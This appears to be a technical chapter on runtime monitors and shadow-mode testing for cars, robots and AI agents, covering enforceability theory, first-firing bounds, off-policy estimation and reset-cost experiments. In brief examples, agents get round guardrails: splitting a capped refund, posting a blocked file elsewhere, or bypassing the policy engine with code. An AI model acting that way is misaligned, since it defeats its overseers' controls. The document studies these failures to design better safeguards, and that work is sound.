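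Ligatti and colleagues use the term "infinite renewal properties" for the rules that this method can handle. If an infinite run obeys such a rule, infinitely many of its prefixes do too, so the automaton keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. If the run breaks the rule, only finitely many of its prefixes obey it, so the releases eventually stop.

The method fails for actions that depend on the outside world. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later, and a monitor may not be able to insert an action that needs a secret key. Braking, for example, can't be delayed, because the car keeps approaching the obstacle while the computer reaches a decision.

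Shadow mode tests little of this mechanism. The log can record "would hold" and "would release", but the changes reach the database at once, so shadow mode doesn't show whether the agent would work properly while its changes were on hold.

### Rules that one power can handle and the other cannot

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, compared the properties that can be judged at runtime with those that can be enforced, and found that neither set contains the other. A property can therefore be enforceable even if a monitor cannot always judge it.

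They judge a system's behaviour with four verdicts: permanently true, currently true, currently false, and permanently false. With these, a monitor can give an informative verdict on every property in their classification. The classification covers the rules engineers usually write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Enforcement is possible only for the class they call response properties. If a run obeys a response property, so do infinitely many of its prefixes, much as with renewal properties.

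A monitor can report after each query whether the rule "from some point on, the agent uses only the new database" is currently true, but enforcing the rule is harder. If an agent alternates between the old and new databases forever, an enforcer that delays each old-database query until the agent next queries the new one will eventually release every query, and the complete run will break the rule. An enforcer that blocks the old database from the start would also block agents that switch permanently to the new one after a week. To treat both kinds of agent correctly, an enforcer would need information about their future queries.

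The opposite mismatch arises with the rule "every request is eventually acknowledged". It can't be monitored under an older definition, which requires that a monitor could still reach a final verdict, because an open request may yet be answered and an answered one may be followed by another request. But an enforcer can hold back everything from the unanswered request onwards until the acknowledgement arrives. This works in the model because both events are treated as output from the same program. If the acknowledgement comes from another company's server, which must receive the request first, holding the request back prevents the acknowledgement from ever being sent.

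### Why a deadline can be judged but not enforced

The failure with most bearing on physical systems involves time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A clock tick is observable but not controllable. They compare two rules, both of them safety properties:

| Rule | Action that completes the violation | Can a monitor prevent it? |
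|---|---|---|
| No login for at least three time units after a failure | A login | Yes, by refusing the login |
| A delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops first | A clock tick | No |

The monitor can detect every breach of the delivery rule by counting ticks from the request and logging a breach if a fourth tick arrives without a delivery. It cannot enforce the rule, because the trace obeys the rule until the fourth tick, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. The rule makes an exception for a system that stops before the deadline, but the monitor terminates a program only when it intercepts a preventable action that would break the rule.

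Schneider had already noticed that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the last step. Basin and colleagues turned this observation into an exact test. A rule can be enforced by halting only if every violation traces back to an action that the monitor could have prevented. They also proved that a computer can apply this test to any rule that a finite state machine can express, although the computation may grow very quickly with the size of the rule. For some richer rule languages, no algorithm can decide whether a rule passes the test.

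The minimum braking distance from the opening examples fails the test. If another car cuts in, the gap drops below the minimum through an action that the computer can observe but not prevent. The log entry "gap too small" is correct, but no braking could have prevented the violation. The computer can instead enforce a rule about its own actions, such as "brake whenever the gap is below the minimum", but obeying that rule does not guarantee the minimum gap.

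### Answering before the action or after it

An evaluator that only keeps a log can take longer and use later events that make the answer clearer, but an enforcer has to decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) build their framework in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* on this difference. Prospective evaluation checks a proposed action before it runs. Retrospective evaluation works from logs of completed steps, so it can detect and report violations but not prevent them.

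In their framework, each policy is a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), which gives the probability that the next action would break the rule. A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s\* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The policy engine combines the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If one policy gives 0.1 and another 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and violations of related rules may well not be. A decision function then turns the score into an intervention, such as ending the task or asking a person to approve the action. Because evaluation is separate from enforcement, the same score can be used with a lenient or a strict decision function.

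Their standard example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Neither step is a violation by itself, but the sequence is. A prospective evaluator checks the email when the agent proposes it, with the database read already on record, and can block it. A retrospective evaluator identifies the same violation after the email has been sent.

Prospective evaluation also has less information, because the proposed action has not yet produced a result. Before a database query runs, the evaluator has only the text of the query, whereas afterwards it can check whether the returned records contain personal data. A rule can therefore look more accurate in a shadow test on completed logs than it would be at the moment of decision. A fair shadow test should use only information available before the action and record when each answer was ready. Experiments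 are needed to determine how early alarms come in practice.

Retrospective evaluation is sometimes the only choice. A company that uses another firm's agent may receive logs but be unable to intercept actions. Interception can also miss actions, since an agent that can write and run code might call a tool directly and bypass the policy engine. Kaptein and colleagues describe complete interception as an unproven architectural assumption, and their conceptual paper reports no experiments.

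### LeanSafeHRC, a monitor with machine-checked proofs

*LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, so the proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the monitor. Otherwise, someone would have to show separately that the program matches the design the proofs cover.

The monitor receives a description of the current situation and a configuration that sets a warning distance, a stop distance, and limits on speed and contact force. It first assigns a risk level from the distance between person and robot. Excessive speed, excessive force or an emergency signal can then raise the level but never lower it. A table lists the actions permitted at each level, and the monitor selects the least restrictive of them.

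| Risk level | What leads to it | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No limit exceeded | All four actions | Continue |
| Warning | A person within the warning distance, or excessive speed | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | A person within the stop distance, or excessive force | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
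| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Keeping the set of permitted actions separate from the chosen action would be useful in shadow mode. Suppose the monitor finds a warning-level risk and the existing controller stops the robot. The monitor would have chosen a different action, but the table also permits stopping. An engineer who compared only the chosen actions would count this as a disagreement, although the robot was only more cautious than necessary.

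Rashid proves three main theorems:

- **Policy soundness:** the chosen action is always one that the table permits at the assessed risk level.
- **Safe continuation:** the monitor chooses "continue" only if it has assessed the risk as safe.
- **Minimal intervention:** no permitted action is less restrictive than the chosen one.

He also proves that the monitor is deterministic and that it gives the expected results in seven scenarios, from a robot working alone to an emergency.

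The theorems hold for every configuration and every description of the situation, including wrong ones. If a faulty sensor reports that a person touching the robot is two metres away, the monitor may choose "continue" without violating any theorem. The same can happen if an engineer sets both the warning and stop distances too short. Rashid leaves sensing outside the proofs and makes each application responsible for its own thresholds. The monitor evaluates each situation independently, so it does not predict where a person is about to move.

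The theorems also cover only what happens up to the monitor's output, so all of them would remain true if the monitor ran in shadow mode and the robot ignored it. They do not show that the controller obeys a stop command or that the arm stops before it reaches the person. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

### What a correct evaluator guarantees about an enforcer

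An engineer can build a correct halting enforcer from an evaluator that correctly judges every finite trace against a safety property, if four more conditions hold. Every relevant action must reach the evaluator before it happens, the answer must come back in time, the enforcer must be able to prevent whichever action would complete a violation, and the monitored system must be unable to corrupt or bypass the enforcer. The enforcer then prevents the first violation and never cuts short a run that obeys the rule. A shadow run can provide evidence about the timing and, if another record exists to compare with the log, about whether actions reach the evaluator. It cannot show that a block would work, because it never blocks anything.

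Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe (2016), in *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software*, proved that their monitor raises no false alarms and detects every deviation, provided that its user establishes the assumptions of the proof. The monitor compares a program with its specification, so a false alarm here means an alarm about a program that follows the specification. If the specification is too strict, the monitor will flag harmless behaviour, and those alarms will count as correct under the theorem. The proof covers only detection; a larger system around the monitor suspends the program and diagnoses the fault.

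A correct verdict does not show that the intervention is safe. In Schneider's model, a halted program takes no more steps, and the steps it has already taken obey the rule. But a car that stops on a motorway can still be hit by a truck, and a robot arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand may keep pressing. Engineers need a separate argument that the state after the intervention is better than the one it prevented.

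Software agents have a similar problem, because they keep acting after an action is blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, finds that runtime monitors give guarantees only one or a few steps ahead, and that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. An agent blocked from emailing a file might instead post it somewhere the rule's author never considered.

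*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory of Schneider and of Ligatti and colleagues to such agents, and identifies four ways they may not fit the theory's assumptions: the component that judges an action may be wrong, the action may be irreversible, it may carry unlimited data, and hostile text may steer what the agent proposes. The paper's guarantees therefore either take a fixed set of judgements as correct or only limit risk, under stated statistical assumptions. The paper also proves that, for irreversible actions, error rates measured without enforcing a guardrail, as in shadow mode, are not always enough to determine the best available balance between safety and usefulness once the guardrail is enforced.

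## What a shadow log can and cannot predict

Because shadow mode runs in open loop, its log can predict only part of what would happen under enforcement.

Some notation helps to show which part. Let π be the system's policy, the function that picks an action in each state s. In shadow mode, π controls everything. Under enforcement, the rule replaces some of its actions, which produces a second policy, ρ:

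*ρ(s) = π(s) if the rule accepts π(s), and the rule's own action otherwise.*

Over a run of T steps, π and ρ take the system through different distributions of states, d(π) and d(ρ). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines similar distributions for programs that learn to copy an expert. The shadow log is a sample from d(π), but the number of interventions, false alarms and misses after promotion depends on d(ρ).

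### The two histories agree until the first firing

Suppose the system runs through the same day twice, with the same customers, traffic and random choices, once with the rule in shadow mode and once with it enforced. The two histories are identical until the rule fires, because π and ρ choose the same actions until then. The rule therefore first fires at the same moment and in the same state in both runs. The system then intervenes only in the enforced run, so anything that follows may differ.

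A shadow log gives a sound estimate of how many runs would include at least one intervention, but not of the total number of interventions, because enforcing the rule the first time it fired would have changed the rest of the run.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, used this fact to study a guard that checks each tool call an AI agent proposes. In one set of tests, they started guarded and unguarded runs from the same saved state and removed the randomness from the agents' choices. The two transcripts should then be identical until the first call the guard would stop. They were identical in 82.8% of pairs, and the researchers counted only those. Among the counted runs that contained an attack, 72.6% included a call the guard would stop. The figure for harmless tasks was 76.2%, largely because the test gave agents no permission to change anything.

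A result from cryptography turns the argument into a limit on how much enforcement can change. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, calls it the Difference Lemma. Let A be the event that a run ends in harm without enforcement, B the event that it ends in harm with enforcement, and F the event that the rule fires at least once. If A and B coincide whenever F does not happen, then

|Pr[A] − Pr[B]| ≤ Pr[F].

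This holds because runs in which the rule never fires contribute equally to both probabilities. Any difference must come from runs in which it fires, and those make up a fraction Pr[F] of the total.

Suppose a braking rule fires on 2% of trips in shadow mode, and 0.10% of trips end in a crash, including 0.04% in which the rule never fires. Enforcement can't prevent the crashes in which the rule never fires, so the crash rate under enforcement is at least 0.04%. It is at most 2.04%, if every trip with an intervention ends in a crash. The log alone is therefore compatible with both a 60% cut in crashes and a twentyfold increase. If the rule fired on only one trip in a million, the same argument shows that enforcement could add or prevent at most one crash per million trips.

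The limit gets looser when costs build up over a run. Suppose the rule changes the action on a share ε of steps, and each step costs at most 1. The chance that the rule fires at all in T steps is at most Tε, and a firing can alter the cost of up to T steps, so the average total cost can change by up to T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the rule changes one action in every ten runs on average, yet the average cost per run could change by 10. Ross and colleagues present the same bound for a program that copies an expert and errs on a share ε of the expert's states. One error can take the program to states the expert never visited, where it may keep making errors. If the system recovers quickly, so that one changed action alters the cost of the rest of the run by at most u, the average total cost changes by at most uTε.

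This prediction assumes that enforcement has no influence before the rule fires, but customers who know about a refund cap may ask for less from the start. The prediction also assumes that runs are separate. If the tool refuses a customer on Monday and the customer comes back on Tuesday, both days belong to the same run. An engineer who treats each day as a separate run will miss any effect of Monday's refusal on Tuesday's request.

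### A braking rule and the car behind

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a steady deceleration of v²/2d. The rule fires when the required deceleration passes 4 m/s². For this car, that happens 50 m from the obstacle, because 20² ÷ (2 × 50) = 4.

If neither the driver nor the rule brakes, the speed stays at 20 m/s and the required deceleration rises. If the rule brakes at 4 m/s² starting at 50 m, the speed falls just fast enough to keep the required deceleration constant.

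| Distance to obstacle | Speed in shadow mode | Deceleration needed | Speed under enforcement | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 20 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 17.9 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 20 m/s | 10 m/s² | 12.6 m/s | 4 m/s² |

Only the top row is the same in both histories. Suppose the engineer is also testing an emergency rule that fires when the car would have to brake harder than 5 m/s² to stop in time. In the shadow log, it fires just under 40 m from the obstacle. If the car enforced the 4 m/s² rule, the emergency rule would never fire in this scene. The number of log entries is also misleading. At ten readings a second, a car that doesn't brake adds about 25 "would brake" entries before it reaches the obstacle, whereas enforcement would have produced one continuous braking action.

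A second car follows 20 m behind, also at 20 m/s. Its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once braking, so the follower needs a gap of at least the distance it covers while its driver reacts, which is 20 × 1.5 = 30 m. It has only 20 m, so it hits the front car about 4.1 seconds after that car starts to brake, while moving 6 m/s faster than it.

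No shadow log contains this collision, because in shadow mode the front car didn't brake. A rear sensor could record the 20 m gap, but not how the driver behind would have responded. A driver who reacted within one second would have stopped in time, and so would one who took 1.5 seconds but braked at more than 5 m/s².

Whether the braking was a mistake depends on the obstacle. If it was a stalled truck that the driver hadn't noticed, being hit from behind at 6 m/s is much better than hitting the truck at 20 m/s. If it was a soda can, the rule caused a crash when nothing dangerous was ahead.

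### A refund cap and the agent's next move

In the refund tool, the agent itself is often the party that reacts. Suppose the cap is $500 and an agent tries to issue a $600 refund. The shadow log contains one "would deny", but whether enforcement would have made only one refusal and saved $600 depends on what the agent would have done after the refusal.

| What the agent does after the refusal | Refusals | Money paid |
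|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 1 | $0 |
| Tries the same refund three more times | 4 | $0 |
| Issues two refunds of $300 | 1 | $600 |
| Asks a supervisor, who approves | 1 | $600, later |

The shadow log is the same in all four cases. If the agent splits the refund, the log correctly predicts the number of refusals, but the savings it predicts are completely wrong. The rule allows both $300 refunds, so it would also look successful in the enforced system's log unless someone added up the payments by customer.

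Experiments have found several of these reactions in real agents. In a separate customer-service test, Sankar and colleagues found that one small language model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions, about 1.9 per action. When the guard explained which rule the call had broken, the figure fell to 1.4. The wording of a refusal therefore affects how often a rule fires, but agents never see that wording in shadow mode. Across five models, agents then met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 cases after a bare refusal and 48 after an explanation.

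Other agents abandon feasible tasks after a guardrail fires, which *AgentGuard* (2026) names as its main remaining problem. The paper tests learned guardrails on a coding agent. Three reviewers judged the guardrails' effect on 300 runs, and in 55 of them the guardrails made the agent lose useful work. A shadow log would show that each of those guardrails fired, but not the work that the agent then dropped.

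Blocking can also change how safe the rest of the run is. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that decides whether to block each action using a model's forecast of its consequences. Safety scores rose for all four agents tested on office-style software tasks, but results were mixed on simulated household tasks. There, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell from 28% to 21% for another. For a third, the share of attempted actions that failed rose from 6% to 13%.

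The same researchers also tested each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment before allowing it. Violations still occurred later in the runs, and the safety score was about the same as with ordinary forecasts (84.7 and 85.1 out of 100).

People also adapt. Customers may learn to ask for $499, and drivers who often follow cars with automatic braking may leave more room. These changes take time and can spread from person to person, so the effects of enforcement may differ between the first week and the sixth month.

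### How much a clean log proves

Even where the first-firing argument holds, a log is only a sample. Suppose a rule produces no false alarms in n independent trials. If the true chance of a false alarm per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call p the 95% upper bound because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

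Thirty days without a false alarm put an upper bound of 9.5% on the daily chance of one, so the rule might still misfire almost three times a month. The team needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in a thousand. Drug-safety specialists face the same problem when a trial records no case of a suspected side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes 3/n as their standard calculation. The calculation only helps if someone would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The equivalent question for a shadow log is who checked the firings.

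What counts toward the sample size n depends on which error is being estimated. An engineer can count trips or requests when estimating the false alarm rate, but only real dangers when estimating the miss rate, and these are rare. If a month of driving contains ten real dangers and the rule fires in all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, no matter how many uneventful kilometres the cars covered.

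Rare triggers cause a similar problem. Suppose one trip in 10,000 passes an object that always causes a false radar detection. A fleet that logs 3,000 trips has a 74% chance of never meeting one. Its clean log would be accurate, and so would the resulting upper bound of one false trigger per thousand trips, but a fleet that enforced the rule on a million trips a day would still brake unnecessarily about 100 times a day.

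The formula also requires independent trials, which driving and customer service rarely provide. Ten sensor readings taken in one second, for example, describe the same scene. Failures cluster because a system that receives inputs it handles badly tends to keep receiving similar ones for a while. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes.

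Clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose the refund tool handles the same promotion and mostly the same customers throughout each five-day working week, so that each week behaves like a single trial. Thirty clean working days then count as only six trials, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 39%.

Salako and Zhao also show that an assessor who is unsure whether trials are independent can, in some circumstances, justify less confidence after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. This is because a long run without failures could come from a reliable system or from an unreliable one whose failures arrive in bursts, while isolated failures among many successes are evidence against bursts. Salako and Zhao further find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long enough run of good results will eventually lower that confidence.

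### Missing labels and changing conditions

Counting false alarms requires judging each firing, which is easier in shadow mode than under enforcement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. If nothing interferes after the decision, later sensor data show whether the plan was safe. If the monitor brakes and the car stays safe, the outcome does not show whether the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

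Drivers often intervene while a rule runs in shadow mode. If the log contains "would brake now" and the driver brakes half a second later, the safe outcome doesn't show whether the rule was right. These cases matter most, because attentive drivers tend to brake when the danger is real. If an engineer leaves these cases out, false alarms will be overrepresented in the remaining firings. If the engineer counts them all as correct, needless braking by drivers will make the rule look better than it is.

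A log can also be too coarse to show which kinds of errors a monitor made. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only that there were four errors, without showing how many were missed dangers, which are far worse than false alarms. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their calculations assume that the labels are correct, so doubtful labels would add further uncertainty.

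Sometimes a shadow log lacks an input that a rule needs, because that input exists only under enforcement. One rule in *LEANGUARD* requires a customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. The unguarded runs had no confirmation records, so Sankar and colleagues couldn't evaluate this rule on them. In the guarded runs, the rule accounted for 338 of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped.

Finally, conditions change between the shadow period and enforcement. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates several sources of change, three of which apply directly to a monitored system. The same situation may produce different sensor readings, as after a camera upgrade. The same software may select different actions on new hardware or at lower numerical precision. The same action may have a different effect, as when a road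 freezes, so a shadow log that is accurate for July can give the wrong braking distances for January.

A shadow log can also become outdated when other safety measures change. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes risk scores for people awaiting trial that rely on data from before bail reforms and new support services. The scores still predict the higher rearrest rates of the earlier period, and critics call them "zombie predictions". A refund rule's shadow log has the same weakness if it ended before the shop introduced a separate fraud check, because that check now stops many of the requests the rule would have caught.

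### Estimating what follows an intervention

Four methods can extract more from a shadow period or supplement it. Each depends on an assumption that the log itself cannot confirm.

The engineer can count only the first firing in each run and discard everything after it. This method needs the fewest assumptions, namely that runs are separate and that enforcement changes nothing before the rule fires. It gives the share of runs in which the rule would intervene and the limits from Shoup's lemma, but not how those runs would end under enforcement.

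A shadow log can also predict the outcome if the intervention ends the run, because nothing follows that could differ. *SafeMCP* (2026) relies on this to compare safeguards for AI agents. It recorded 144 test cases without any safeguard and scored most of the stop-only safeguards on the recordings. It tested two other safeguards live because they make the agent choose again or remove tools from its reach. This method works in a benchmark, where a stopped case is over. In deployment, the log may not predict the outcome, because a customer whose session ends can open another and a car that stops is still on the road.

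An engineer can load the recorded scene into a simulator at the moment the rule first fired and let the rule act. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, propose this for driving functions that run passively in customers' cars. They use the later part of the recording to infer what each surrounding driver intended, then simulate how those drivers would have reacted to the function.

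The result is reliable only if the simulated reactions are realistic, and a small error in them can reverse it. In the braking example, a simulated following driver stops safely with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds but crashes with one of 1.5 seconds. Running the scene with a range of reaction times and reporting the share of runs that end in a collision is more honest than reporting a single result. For the refund agent, a team could replay the conversation in a test environment with the refusal in place. This tests the real agent, but the team still has to invent the customer's replies.

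**Off-policy estimation.** Statisticians have methods for estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The basic one weights each logged case by how much more likely the new policy was to take the same action:

estimate = average of r × ρ(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here r is the result of the case, such as money saved, and π(a|s) and ρ(a|s) are the probabilities that each policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the live system refuses a random 10% of refunds above $500. To estimate the effect of refusing all of them, the formula gives each refusal a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so that it also represents nine similar requests that were approved. The approved requests get a weight of zero.

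A pure shadow log contains no refusals, so every request on which the rule fires gets a weight of zero, and the estimate covers only the requests on which it doesn't fire. This violates the condition, stated in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a log without randomness as the extreme form of this failure. More data does not help, because even a million approved refunds contain no information about what follows a refusal.

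Standard fixes drop the unsupported cases or give them less weight. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population the estimate describes. For a safety rule, the dropped cases are the ones the estimate is needed for.

Two partial substitutes exist. The first is to compare cases near a decision boundary, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) does. If the shop already enforces a $500 cap, refunds of $499 and $501 are probably much alike, except that the tool refuses the $501 one. Comparing them helps predict the effect of moving the cap to $510 but is little help with $5,000, and a shop with no cap yet can't make the comparison. The second substitute, in driving, is to use the variation in how people drive, since they brake in some scenes and not in others that look similar. But a driver who brakes may have noticed a child on the pavement that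 the sensors missed, and the analysis would then mistake the effect of that danger for an effect of braking.

The remaining method is to collect the missing data with a canary, enforcing the rule on a small random share of cases, say 5%. A pilot with volunteers or a single department is less representative, because they may behave differently from everyone else.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if nobody knows which policy the data will have to evaluate, the safest design picks among all possible actions with equal probability. The system then takes many bad actions, and the estimates are still imprecise. A team with one candidate rule has a much easier task, because it only needs to choose between the system's action and the rule's action, and only when the rule fires.

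It is better to randomly assign each customer, or each car, to one setting for the whole test than to decide separately at each firing. If each firing has a 5% chance of enforcement, a run with three firings gets all three interventions with a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so almost no run would show what full enforcement is like. A customer in the refund example could also keep trying until the system didn't enforce the rule.

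Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask for more than $500, and the shop enforces the cap for a random 50 of them. It can then compare total payments per customer in the two groups, and the totals will include any refunds split to stay under the cap. But 50 customers are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of them suffers a serious consequence, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such harm is still about 6%.

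The method assumes that one group doesn't affect the other and that a small share behaves like the whole. A group of 50 customers may not discover that two $300 requests get around the cap, but someone in a group of 1,000 may, and may post the trick online. In traffic, the driver behind a test car bears part of the risk but hasn't agreed to the experiment. A team would therefore want evidence from first firings and simulation before it lets even 5% of its cars brake automatically.

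## Experiments in which a monitor's alarms are acted on

Researchers can measure the effect of acting on an alarm by running the same task twice, ignoring the alarm once and acting on it once. In a simulator, they can also return to the moment of the alarm and try each response many times. A shadow log records only the run in which nobody acted on the alarm, and acting on it changes what happens next. In several experiments from 2026, researchers did act on the alarms, and they repeatedly found that a monitor can predict failure well and still be a poor trigger for intervention.

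### Returning to the same moment in a robot's run

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms. The two controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An arm had 220 time steps to complete each task.

The team first ran 1,562 ordinary episodes and saved the complete state of the simulator and controller every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored 10,083 of these states and ran each one forward several times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, producing 128,340 branches. In some branches the controller carried on, while in others the arm first went through a fixed recovery routine of freezing, letting go of anything it was gripping and backing away. To check that the restored states were faithful, the team replayed 3,000 of them, and the arm's joints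 followed the recorded path exactly each time.

A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of finishing the task in the remaining time at 50% or more. On a set of deliberately varied tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Of these failures, 14 contained a recoverable state if the controller could only carry on, and 34 did if the recovery routine was also available. The last recoverable state typically came at step 44 without the routine and step 64 with it, so whether an alarm comes too late depends partly on the response it triggers.

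The routine sometimes made things worse. When the team weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, using the routine instead of carrying on reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one condition and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

### How many false alarms a reset can afford

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. This saves time if the run was going to fail, but throws away a good run if it wasn't. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived the highest false-alarm rate at which this policy is still a net benefit. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on the varied tasks, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for a while. Losses are measured in units of one reset.

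| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm | 0.879 |
| T_f | Length of a failing run | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average step of the alarm in a failing run | 133.0 |
| T_s | Average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.0 steps |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.1 ÷ 97 ≈ 0.00103 |
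| C | Average cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes, including retries | 0.2972 |

A failing run needs a reset whether or not the monitor stops it, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps:

saving = c(T_f − t_d) = 0.00103 × 87 ≈ 0.090

A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt, less the steps that the stopped run no longer takes:

loss = 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa) = 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 ≈ 1.241

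The policy breaks even when total savings equal total losses. If f is the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops, this happens when p × d × saving = (1 − p) × f × loss. Solving for f gives the break-even rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × saving ÷ loss = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 ÷ 1.241 ≈ 1.01%

One false alarm therefore cancels the resets saved by about 14 correct ones. The team had set the monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5% on one set of runs, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%, about seven times the break-even rate. In 1,000 attempts, about 121 correct alarms would save 11 resets, while 63 false alarms would add 78. Acting on the alarms would raise the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%, compared with never intervening.

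Better detection would raise the limit on the false-alarm rate only slightly. If a detector identified every failure at the first step, the limit would be 2.8% to 3.3%. For π0.5, the no-progress monitor's limit was 0.45%, and its actual false-alarm rate was 7.04%.

Apart from the assumed costs, every input to this formula comes from ordinary logs, so a team could calculate the break-even rate during a shadow period. The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so its result would be misleading if resets left something behind, such as a spill on the bench.

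### Good detection scores and poor decisions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also checked whether the usual ways of choosing a monitor would have predicted these losses. They applied five standard measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of a real monitor and a test set. Three of the measures were versions of AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random failing run a higher score than a random successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

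The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts on the five measures. They passed in 0 of 15 when the test was whether stopping and resetting on an alarm cost less than never intervening. A monitor passed only if its whole 95% confidence interval was on the favourable side, so the 0 of 15 result means that none had a demonstrated benefit, and some may have made little difference. The 75 verdicts also overlap, because they come from applying related measures to the same runs.

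Part of the problem was that every failing run lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs ended sooner. A score based only on elapsed time could therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the team scored the no-progress monitor only on the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that used no sensors and stopped any run still going at step 168 added 0.0038 resets per task, compared with 0.0835 for the no-progress monitor.

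Another monitor, which read the controller's internal signals, ranked runs well but had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% against a target of 5%. A threshold that works on one set of runs can therefore fail badly on another, which is a reason to measure the false-alarm rate on fresh data before enforcing the rule.

Sending alarms to a gentler recovery routine instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was still not shown to be better than leaving the robot alone. The team also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost directly. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs.

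The exceptions came where failures were common. In three of six evaluations with the weakened controllers, acting on alarms from the monitor that read internal signals led to fewer resets per task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. The formula helps to explain this, because the factor p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, rises from 0.16 at a failure rate of 13.7% to 0.52 at 34%.

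The experiments used no physical robot, and the relative weights of runs and resets were assumptions. The team counted a typical successful run as equivalent to a tenth of a reset. Raising that to half a reset still left the no-progress monitor with a net loss equivalent to 0.055 resets per task.

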